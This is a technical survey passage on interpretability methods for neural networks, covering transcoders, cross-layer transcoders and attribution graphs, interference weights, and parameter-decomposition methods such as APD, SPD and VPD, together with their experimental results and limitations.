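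The most convincing experiments on real models change a specific part of a representation and check how the output responds. When Engels and colleagues moved an activation around the weekday circle, the model's answer changed to the day they had predicted. In the work on absorption, switching off the latent for "short" stopped affecting the spelling task once the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction. This showed which part of the latent mattered, which the size of the original effect could not show. Changing an answer is not enough to show that an SAE has found the features the model uses, because SAEs whose directions had to stay fairly close to random ones did about as well at causal editing as fully trained SAEs.

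Guo and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the effect of a specified intervention. They say it is a broader question whether a latent is necessary for a behaviour, sufficient for it or the only mechanism behind it. That question is much harder to answer for a language model than for coloured shapes, because thousands of neurons in the next layer take the activation as input, and a researcher has to know what they compute before predicting how each explanation would differ.

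## Approximating a layer's computation instead of its activations

An SAE's latents can look meaningful without showing what the next layer does with them. Working that out is hard because a feed-forward layer has thousands of neurons, many of them polysemantic. In another group of redesigns, researchers train a sparse network to approximate the layer's output from its input, so that they can read the computation from this substitute.

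### Transcoders

Instead of rebuilding an activation, a transcoder takes in what enters a feed-forward layer and predicts what comes out. Others had suggested the idea before Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, tested it in detail. If x is the layer's input and y its output, the transcoder uses an SAE's formulas to turn x into a prediction ŷ, and training minimises

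loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The main change is that the target is y instead of x. Each latent still reads from a direction eᵢ and writes to a direction dᵢ.

The new target addresses one of the critics' constructed cases. In the squaring layer, an SAE has to reconstruct all ten neurons' values, but a transcoder only has to produce x², so all its latents write along the direction that represents x². The transcoder could still divide the range of x differently from the way the neurons do.

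Transcoders also make it easier to see how features in different layers are connected. If one SAE is placed before a feed-forward layer and another after it, any link between their latents passes through the layer's neurons. The link's strength depends on the input, so a link measured on one text may be absent on another. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), raising a from 0 to 1 has no effect when b is 0 but raises the neuron's value by 1 when b is 1.

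With a transcoder in each layer, the direct contribution of latent i to a latent j in a later layer is

fᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The first factor depends on the text, while the second is fixed by the transcoders' weights and can be calculated without running the model. If dᵢ · eⱼ is 0.5 and latent i has strength 4, latent i adds 2 to latent j's reading. Latent j's other inputs, some of which arrive through attention, also affect whether it becomes active.

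The same calculation works for tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the vector of every token in GPT-2's vocabulary by the reading direction of one latent in the first layer. The tokens with the highest results included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the latent probably responds to Eastern European surnames.

They also tried to work out what some latents do without reading any text that activates them. They traced one latent in GPT-2's ninth layer back to earlier latents for semicolons, opening brackets, surnames and years, and guessed that it responds to semicolons between academic citations. The latent's strongest activations included the semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is better evidence than a plausible label, because they used the connections to predict the examples. But it tests an explanation of the transcoder's latent, and GPT-2 itself might not have a matching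 variable.

Another test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 37. Earlier work had shown that one feed-forward layer is important for this task. A few transcoder latents recovered most of GPT-2's performance, and it took many more neurons to match them. However, even the full transcoder did not recover all of it, and adding the 24th-ranked latent, which raised the scores of all years about equally, sharply reduced performance.

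### Comparisons with SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's. Of these, 6 transcoder latents and 16 SAE latents seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context. On three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs with the same number of active latents. The researchers tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

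Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a shortcut. Their skip transcoder predicts

ŷ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + Sx

where S is an ordinary matrix with no sparsity. It handles whatever part of the layer is close to linear and leaves the rest to the latents. The table compares skip transcoders with SAEs, using 32 active latents per token. The interpretability score is the accuracy with which a language model judges whether highlighted tokens fit a latent's description.

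| Model | Interpretability, SAE | Interpretability, skip transcoder | Added loss, SAE | Added loss, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 74.6% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 78.4% | 89.5% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

On Pythia 160M, a plain transcoder scored 85.4% for interpretability but added 1.23% to the loss, slightly more than the SAE. Predicting the output therefore made the latents easier to describe, and the shortcut made the predictions more accurate. But no latent explains what the shortcut, S, does, and Paulo and colleagues leave its interpretation to future work.

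These scores share a weakness that Heap and colleagues found when they ran the same kind of test on random networks. Transcoders were also no better than SAEs at avoiding absorption. Paulo and colleagues expected this, because training still favors having a specific latent take over from a general one, even with a different target.

### Penalising the connections

A transcoder's training limits how many latents are active but not how many connections they have. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, penalise the connections directly. They train one TopK SAE on a feed-forward layer's input and another on its output, and measure how much each output latent changes when each input latent changes slightly. These slopes form a matrix J, called the Jacobian. The loss is

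loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) · Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|

where k is the number of latents active in each SAE. With 32,000 latents on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, J would have about a trillion entries. But only connections between active latents matter, so with k = 32 there are at most 1,024 per token. Training a pair of Jacobian SAEs takes about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

On Pythia models, as long as λ was not too high, the penalty removed most of the large connections while barely affecting reconstruction or interpretability scores. A slope describes only small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also lowered input latents by 1, a large step compared with their median strength of 2.5. The slope predicted the size of the output latent's change almost exactly in 97.7% of pairs.

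They then repeated the experiment on networks with random weights. Connections were sparser in the trained networks, even with ordinary SAEs, and the penalty increased sparsity much more in the trained networks than in the random ones. Sparse connections therefore partly reflect something the network learned. This measure distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which interpretability scores failed to do, but it describes the connections as a whole and can't show that any particular latent is right.

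The coloured shapes example shows why it can't. Its two models have identical activations, but one computes with colours and shapes and the other with whole objects. Suppose the output latents match the next layer's neurons, while the input latents can be either separate or merged. The table gives the penalty on a blue square, omitting the constant λ/k², and the number of connections in the whole dictionary.

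| Next layer computes with | Penalty, separate | Penalty, merged | Connections, separate | Connections, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 2 | 1.41 | 4 | 8 |
| Whole objects | 2 | 1.41 | 8 | 4 |

The Jacobian penalty is lower for merged latents regardless of the model, for much the same reason that the L1 penalty is in an ordinary SAE. The total number of connections does distinguish the models, since it is lowest for each model's correct latents. But the Jacobian penalty is computed on one token at a time, so it doesn't measure how many different connections a latent has across all inputs.

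A method from the previous year had pursued sparse connections without a large dictionary. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, assumed that a network has no more features than dimensions. Working back from the last layer, they treated each layer as follows:

1. Find the directions along which activations vary, drop those with almost no variation, and rescale the rest to vary equally.
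2. Calculate how the next layer's features respond to each direction, using the Jacobian on many inputs.
3. Rotate the axes to line up with the strongest responses, drop directions with no effect, and scale the others by their importance.

In the squaring layer, the method would keep the direction for x² and discard the other nine. In two toy networks, a small image classifier and a transformer trained on modular addition, it isolated features that mattered to later layers, and Bushnaq and colleagues could interpret some of them from their connections.

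The method did not work well on two language models, GPT-2 Small and a model trained on children's stories. Connections were sometimes sparser than with principal component analysis but still fairly dense, and the features were no easier to interpret. One possible reason is that language models store more features than they have dimensions, so no rotation of the axes could separate them all.

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

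SAEs trained on different layers often learn similar latents, because a feature written to the residual stream tends to stay there. A crosscoder avoids this duplication by reading activations from several layers and reconstructing all of them from one shared set of latents. Like an SAE, it approximates activations rather than a layer's computation.

A cross-layer transcoder applies the idea to computation. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the output of that layer's feed-forward component and all later ones. The prediction for layer 3, for example, is

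ŷ₃ = D₁→₃ f₁ + D₂→₃ f₂ + D₃→₃ f₃

where f₁ lists the strengths of the latents that read at layer 1, and D₁→₃ holds the directions they write at layer 3. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained such transcoders at Anthropic on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 10 million and 30 million latents respectively.

Replacing every feed-forward layer at once is a severe test, since errors in early layers affect all the later ones. With the largest transcoder, the 18-layer model's most likely next token was the same as before in 50% of cases. To leave out easy tokens, the test included only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

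To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and position. They also fix the attention patterns, and the factors the model uses to rescale activations, at their original values. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt, and each latent's reading is a sum of contributions from earlier ones. The researchers draw these contributions as an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt to the predicted token. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no explanation themselves.

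A full graph can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about 90% of the nodes, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

One graph shows Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Some latents track the approximate size of the sum, and others track its last digit, including one that responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The researchers tested the graph by suppressing the latents for the final 6. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the approximate size but added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for the final 9 should give an answer ending in 2, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91, so this explanation is only partly right.

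Cross-layer transcoders gave shorter and more complete explanations than separate transcoders for each layer. In one pair of graphs for the same prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. In another pair, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node, compared with 37% for per-layer transcoders. The two scored almost the same, 0.80 and 0.78, on a more lenient measure that counts partial explanations. Per-layer transcoders are still in use, for example in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

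A graph can account for most of the influence on the output and still leave out the most interesting step. Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, and it picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a latent that marked B as the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. That step depended on attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. When a request for malware was written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the model's refusal to its source.

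Cross-layer transcoders also divide concepts more finely than a person would. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no latent was active on all twelve. The researchers often group similar latents by hand to deal with this, which brings human judgement back into the explanation.

### A different route to the same output

A transcoder can predict a layer's output correctly without computing it the way the layer does. Similarly, two sorting programs can return the same list by different methods, and someone who studied one would learn little about how the other works. This is less of a risk with an SAE, which is only meant to describe what an activation contains.

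*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrated the problem using a layer that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. For each number x, the layer adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random sparse lists learned almost exactly these two terms for each number. Olah then made about 5% of the training examples the same list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra latent that activated on this list and produced the layer's whole output.

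The extra latent reduces activity because the correct method needs three latents for the repeated list. It formed only when the data contained repetition and the training rewarded sparsity. The original layer had memorised nothing, so the transcoder had learned a mechanism that the layer didn't use.

The two mechanisms produce the same output for the repeated list, but their outputs differ when the list changes. Suppose the extra latent adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2, applies a ReLU and writes the result in all three places. It correctly outputs 1, 1, 1 for the repeated list. If the first number rises to 1.1, the original layer changes only its first output, while the latent raises all three to 1.1.

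Olah therefore tried training the transcoder to match the original layer's slopes as well as its outputs. This "Jacobian matching" removed the memorised latent but left some other latents slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary and expects that perfect matching would be wrong in a real model, because some of the model's slopes are side effects of superposition.

Each per-layer transcoder must match the real model after a single layer, which limits its ability to learn mechanisms the model doesn't use. This constraint is weaker for cross-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a small network that takes four inputs and computes whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The network's weights were set by hand so that four neurons in the first layer check the two pairs and a neuron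 in the second layer combines the results.

A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer latents was ever active. Its first-layer latents worked as a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. Cutting the link between the layers destroys the original network's answer, so the transcoder had left out a necessary step. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network recovered both steps.

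The difference comes from the training loss. Once a latent is active, writing to more layers adds little to the loss. Anthropic's penalty depends on the length of all a latent's writing directions joined into one vector, so writing equally to four layers incurs about twice the penalty of writing to one, not four times. The loss is therefore lower when an early latent writes the answer in advance than when a later latent computes it.

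Signs of the same shortcut also appeared in real language models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained together had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the answer came from latents in the first two layers.

Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders also led to different explanations of one behaviour. Gemma can recite the MIT software licence, including the word "sell" at the end of a list of verbs. The per-layer transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which were also active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing these latents changed Gemma's output from "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no such latents, and its graph looked like pure memorisation.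 The suppression experiment supports the per-layer account, but the true circuit is unknown and the cross-layer account could be right.

Readers disagreed about how much the toy result matters. One cared about a wrong mechanism only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on numbers other than its usual true and false values. Another pointed out that a single layer can solve the whole problem, and asked whether it matters which circuit a researcher sees. The researchers answered that the transcoder is meant to show how the original network solved the task, and that network used two steps. They agreed that unfamiliar inputs would be a useful test, but noted that two different methods of multiplication would give the same answers on every input.

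Their most promising remedy was to penalize a latent separately for each layer it writes to. A reader who had tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers. Another option is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training.

Ameisen and colleagues had described the risk themselves. In one example, a cross-layer transcoder collapsed a long chain of "Copenhagen" latents into the first layer, which simplified the graph but hid a loop in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents strengthened each other. They therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing latents in the real model. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first one off. Attribution graphs were fairly reliable for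 nearby steps but much less so for long chains. When they compared the effects of a change in the replacement model and the real model, the directions matched well one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over further layers.

### Connections that don't help the model

An attribution graph explains a model's behaviour on one prompt. To explain its behaviour in general, a researcher would want to read the fixed connections dᵢ · eⱼ, often called virtual weights, for all latents at once. Many of these weights are misleading because thousands or millions of latents share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions. Their directions overlap, so almost every pair has some connection whether or not the model uses it. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, say they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid this interference.

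In the 18-layer model, for example, many of the strongest connections of a latent for naming games were to latents with no clear relation to games. Ameisen and colleagues got more sensible results by giving more weight to pairs of latents that are active together. But this correction misses inhibition, because a latent that always suppresses another is never active at the same time as it. Fixed connections were also easier to interpret when the researchers looked only at latents active on addition problems.

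In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured the problem in a one-layer model small enough to study exhaustively, with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They replaced its feed-forward layer with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and wrote out every direct connection between tokens, positions, latents and outputs, including those through attention. This gave about 331 million virtual weights. They kept the transcoder's error as a separate correction, so the rewritten model behaved exactly like the original.

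They measured two properties of each weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, estimated with the same Fisher formula that weighs an SAE's errors by their effect. Its helpfulness is how much the prediction loss rises when they remove it. A harmful weight has negative helpfulness, because the model predicts better without it. Helpfulness takes a lot of computation to measure for many kinds of weight, so they estimated it for samples.

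A clear case of interference occurs when the model has to predict the final "E" in "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The largest weight leading directly from "IN" to an output promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse. It does little damage because other parts of the model outweigh it, and it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

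In general, a weight's size did not reliably indicate whether it was helpful or harmful, as both kinds appeared among the largest and the smallest weights. The largest weights of a latent for Chinese text promoted Chinese characters, but those of a latent for French word endings promoted Arabic script. A third latent, active on line breaks in computer code, had its largest positive inputs from token positions. Other position inputs arriving through attention nearly cancelled these, so the direct weights alone made position seem much more important than it was.

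Effectiveness was a better guide, since the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed at moderate effectiveness. The loss was 3.38 before any weights were removed. Removing the least effective 70% of all weights raised it by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

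Even so, the remaining 15% comes to about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, 47.6% of weights were helpful on average, so a better way of detecting interference would not shrink the list much without removing useful weights. An estimated 2.4% of all weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights, and the estimate ignores how removing many weights together might change their effects.

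A better dictionary would not necessarily solve this. The connection from "IN" to "utions" links an input token to an output token, with no learned latent at either end, so no error in the transcoder can explain it. Turner and colleagues still suspect the description is so long because they chose the wrong units. If the model uses groups such as parts of speech, one connection between groups could replace thousands between individual tokens.

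*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes a training method that keeps each latent's list of connections short by letting it depend on only a few earlier latents. This is close to counting connections across the whole dictionary, which gave the right answer for the coloured shapes. The method also pushes training further towards imitating the model by some simpler route, so its circuits would need the same tests on the original model as any others. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference in methods that split up a network's original weights, because the resulting parts also communicate through the residual stream.

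## Decomposing the weights

A transcoder is a separate network with its own weights, so it can produce the right output through a computation the model never performs. Some critics of SAEs therefore gave up on substitute networks and began to split the model's own weights into parts. If the parts add up to the original weights, running them all together is the same as running the model, and any part a researcher removes was in the model.

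The hard part is choosing the split, since there are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum.

### Three requirements

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and look for lists of the same length, called components, that meet three requirements:

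- The components add up to the original weights.
- On any one input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- Each component is simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank and it involves few layers.

Rank counts the independent directions a matrix reads. A rank-one matrix reads its input along one direction and writes the result along one direction.

The aim of decomposing the weights is to find the shortest accurate description of what the network does. A neuron-by-neuron description is accurate but long. If a model stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers, a single component could hold all the relevant weights. Removing that component should affect only inputs where the model uses that fact.

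During training, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters on an input. It keeps the k most important components and adjusts them so that together they reproduce the network's output.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on networks small enough that they knew, or thought they knew, the right answer. One network stored five features in two dimensions, and APD found a component for each. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 10% too short. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, could have found at most two parts. Another network computed x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs using only 50 neurons, so each neuron had to contribute to several functions. APD found a component for each function, even when the neurons were spread over two layers, although some components also contained part of a second function.

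APD is impractical for larger networks. Every component is as big as the whole network, so 10,000 components would take up as much memory as 10,000 copies of it. The researcher also has to guess k, and the method worked only within a narrow range of settings.

### Removing pieces at random

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a cheaper and less fragile method, SPD. It works as follows:

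1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so features in superposition can each have their own.
2. For each input, let a small trained network give every piece an importance g between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply each piece by a random number between g and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays as it is, while a piece with importance 0 can end up anywhere between fully present and absent.
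4. Run the network with these altered pieces and compare its output with the original.

Training reduces

loss = ‖W − Σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ‖² + β₁ · (change in output) + β₂ · Σᵢ gᵢᵖ

where vᵢ is the direction that piece i reads and uᵢ the direction it writes. The last term pushes every importance towards zero, so a piece keeps a high importance only if removing it would change the output.

A small matrix shows how this selects a split. Take the three directions 120 degrees apart from the earlier SAE example and make them the columns of W:

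| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second number | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

The matrix W stores three features in two numbers. The next layer reads those numbers along the same three directions and applies a ReLU. We can split W into three pieces, each holding one column, or into two pieces, each holding one row.

Suppose only feature 2 is present, at strength 1, so that W gives (−0.5, 0.87). In the column split, the second piece produces both numbers. The other two pieces multiply inputs of zero, so removing any amount of them changes nothing. In the row split, the network needs both pieces. Without the first row, the next layer gives 0.76 for feature 2 instead of 1. Without the second, it gives 0.25 for feature 2 and a false 0.25 for feature 3. Feature 3 also needs both rows, and feature 1 needs only one. The column split needs one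 piece for each feature, so the importance penalty favours it. SPD found a column split in the network with five features, and the lengths of its pieces were correct to within about 1%.

The random removal also prevents a form of feature splitting. Suppose a layer copies two numbers unchanged. Two rank-one pieces can do this, but the network then needs both on almost every input. If the only inputs are the three directions above, another split seems to need fewer pieces per input. It has one piece for each direction, which reads and writes along that direction, plus leftover weights that make everything sum to the layer's original weights. On the input (1, 0), the first piece alone returns (1, 0), so one piece seems to be enough.

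But random removal sometimes leaves the second piece on. That piece reads −0.5 from this input and adds (0.25, −0.43) to the output, changing it to (1.25, −0.43), so training rejects this split. When the researchers inserted a copying layer into the five-feature network, SPD used exactly two pieces for that layer.

The results for the network with 100 functions were less clear. SPD found 100 pieces in the matrix leading into the neurons, one per function, as APD had. In the matrix leading out, it found 50 pieces that worked as a single block, where APD had found about 100 components. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure what the right answer was, even though they had built the network themselves. They think SPD is right and attribute APD's result to a poor choice of k. But when they raised the weight of the importance penalty, SPD also split the output matrix into roughly one piece per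 function.

### What the weights can settle

Splitting the weights helps with two of the cases critics constructed against SAEs. In the squaring layer, all ten neurons read the same number x, so a single rank-one piece can hold all their input weights. Ten pieces, one per neuron, would also sum to the original weights, but when x is 3 the network would need three of them instead of one. A single piece can also hold the output weights. The decomposition describes a layer that reads x and writes x², without the by-product directions an SAE would find, but it doesn't explain how the ten neurons combine to make a square.

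The colour-and-shape case involves two models with identical activations. In the first, the next layer has separate neurons for blue, red, square and circle. A merged piece for blue squares could read blue and square at half weight each and write the total to the blue and square neurons. On its own, this piece would give both neurons the right values. But the merged piece for blue circles also responds to the blue in a blue square. If it stays on, it raises the blue neuron from 1 to 1.5 and the circle neuron from 0 to 0.5. The merged pieces therefore fail the random-removal test, while separate pieces for each colour and shape pass it, with two in use for each object.

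In the second model, each neuron responds to a whole object, and each neuron's weights can form a single piece. On a blue square, the piece for blue circles adds 1 to its neuron, which has an offset of −1. That neuron stays at zero with or without the piece, so the network needs only one piece, the one for blue squares. Separate pieces for colour and shape would also add up to the network's weights, but the network would need two of them. The same training loss therefore favours colours and shapes in the first model and whole objects in the second. This calculation covers only the most obvious ways to split the weights, and a large network allows many more.

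### A small language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, still removes unimportant pieces at random, but adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of removals, and trains against that combination. Any difference between the pieces and the original weights goes into a leftover part, which the method always treats as unimportant.

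VPD split the model's 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into about 10,000 working pieces, and the model used an average of 205 of them per token. The table shows how well the model predicts text without the part of the matrices left over from the split. The last column shows how far through its training the original model was when it predicted equally well.

| Pieces in use | Prediction loss | Training compute |
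|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces randomly reduced | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 scored about 10% on this measure while replacing only one activation, whereas VPD replaced nearly every matrix. The comparison is only suggestive because the two underlying models differ so much in size.

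The adversary can still find combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal ruins the output. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals and 40 after 320 steps. The researchers don't expect complete robustness, because unused connections interfere slightly with one another, like the interference weights in transcoders, and a long enough search can find combinations in which these small effects add up. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

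The researchers also compared VPD with transcoders by using each to replace all four feed-forward layers at once. VPD increased the prediction loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders with similar sparsity. But VPD is trained on the model's final output, and transcoders usually aren't. Some transcoders that were also trained on the output did better than VPD, adding about 0.23 to the loss compared with 0.42 for VPD.

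Those transcoders were trained on the model's original activations. When they received activations altered by transcoders in earlier layers, their added loss rose to about 3. VPD's added loss stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every arrangement. A transcoder's good performance in one arrangement is therefore weak evidence that it has learned what each layer does.

VPD's pieces were about as easy to interpret as the latents of ordinary transcoders, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. VPD also showed little sign of feature splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, while transcoders used nearly all the latents they had.

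The number of pieces was stable, but the pieces themselves varied with the random start. When the researchers matched each piece's reading or writing direction with the closest one from a run with a different start, the average cosine similarity was only about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for ordinary per-layer transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions, in which case splitting the weights would not produce a single correct list of parts either.

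VPD's clearest advantage over transcoders is that it also decomposes attention, while attribution graphs usually hold attention patterns fixed. One piece of the attention weights responds to verbs such as "is", another responds to the word "it", and together they help the model recognise phrases like "it is". Most such pieces spread across several attention heads. For instance, one head mainly attends to the previous token, but the pair of pieces that produces this behaviour has a similar effect in other heads.

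The researchers also edited the model by hand, choosing a task that seemed to involve few pieces. They changed where one piece writes so that the model finished emoticons with an "o". Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects.

### Larger models

VPD has so far done poorly on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied it to one matrix in each of three models and compared it with their own method, ASPD, and a variant of the transcoder. They gave a language model five texts, four on which one piece was active and one on which another was, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

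| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Transcoder variant | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Cao and colleagues attribute VPD's results partly to its training signal, which travels back from the final output through every later layer. ASPD instead trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they came from. It also ties each piece to a feature of the activations, so the two are always active together. Removing ASPD's pieces from Qwen's weights changed a chosen feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random pieces, while removing VPD's pieces was no more selective than removing random ones.

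These gains come with a risk that ASPD will wrongly merge pieces. It leaves out the random and adversarial removals, which had mixed effects in its tests, and chooses pieces using a sparse description of the activations. In the colour-and-shape case, it could therefore use merged pieces for both models, because it never exposes the error by switching an unneeded piece back on.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) also had trouble with VPD, which in its original form did not match the models' predictions closely enough to be included in their comparison of circuits. Their own method rewrites each matrix as the product of two matrices made up mostly of zeros, so each unit between them reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few. The method needed less than 1% of the data that transcoders needed, and it worked on a matrix from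 a 27-billion-parameter model. At the same prediction loss, its circuits usually needed fewer connections than those from transcoders. But the method counts connections to individual coordinates, and a coordinate of the residual stream has no special role in the model's computation. A unit that uses few coordinates is therefore not necessarily a simple part of that computation.

Another way to save compute is to look only for the components that a model uses on chosen inputs and put everything else into one catch-all part, as Vigouroux and Sharkey do in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. They took a small language model and extracted a submodel that handles only CSS, the language for styling web pages.

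### Choices left to the designer

Using the weights removes some of the guesswork in SAEs, but the researcher still has to decide what counts as simple. Rank alone can hide a mixture. Suppose two unrelated jobs write along the same direction, and the model uses each on 100 tokens but never both at once. Their sum is still a rank-one matrix:

u v₁ᵀ + u v₂ᵀ = u (v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

The importance penalty is the same for one merged piece as for two separate ones, since either way the model uses one piece on each of 200 tokens. VPD therefore has another penalty, which multiplies each use of a piece by log₂(1 + total uses). This penalty is 200 × log₂ 101, or about 1,330, for the separate pieces and 200 × log₂ 201, or about 1,530, for the merged piece. Bushnaq and colleagues added it after seeing signs that some pieces did two unrelated jobs. They say they have no general measure of how simple a piece's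 computation is.

The rank-one assumption can also split a single operation into several pieces, as it does with the layer that copies two numbers. Researchers can group the pieces afterwards, but the grouping depends on how strongly they penalise large groups. VPD's grouping method considers only pieces that are important at the same token, so it can miss a mechanism that works across several tokens.

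The result also depends on the text used for training, because a piece counts as important only if removing it changes the output on that text. If a model has a harmful behaviour that only a rare phrase sets off, the weights behind it may have no effect on that text and could end up in the leftover part, which VPD assumes is unimportant everywhere. This is a serious limitation for an auditor looking for hidden behaviour.

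Finally, a trained network produces the importance scores. In VPD, this network is a transformer that reads the model's activations over the whole passage, including those at later tokens, so its choice of pieces could reveal part of the answer. Switching unimportant pieces back on during training limits this risk but may not remove it.

### Training sparse networks from the start

Researchers can also train networks that are easier to decompose, rather than build a better tool for ordinary networks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they kept fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in a sparse model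 has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it, with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average value. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. Removing the circuit while keeping the rest of the network severely damaged performance.

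The circuit for closing strings has just nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies its type from the second.

Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute this average, and they predicted that the model would fail on longer lists before they saw it do so. The successful prediction is strong evidence for their explanation of the circuit. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

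*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be understood individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

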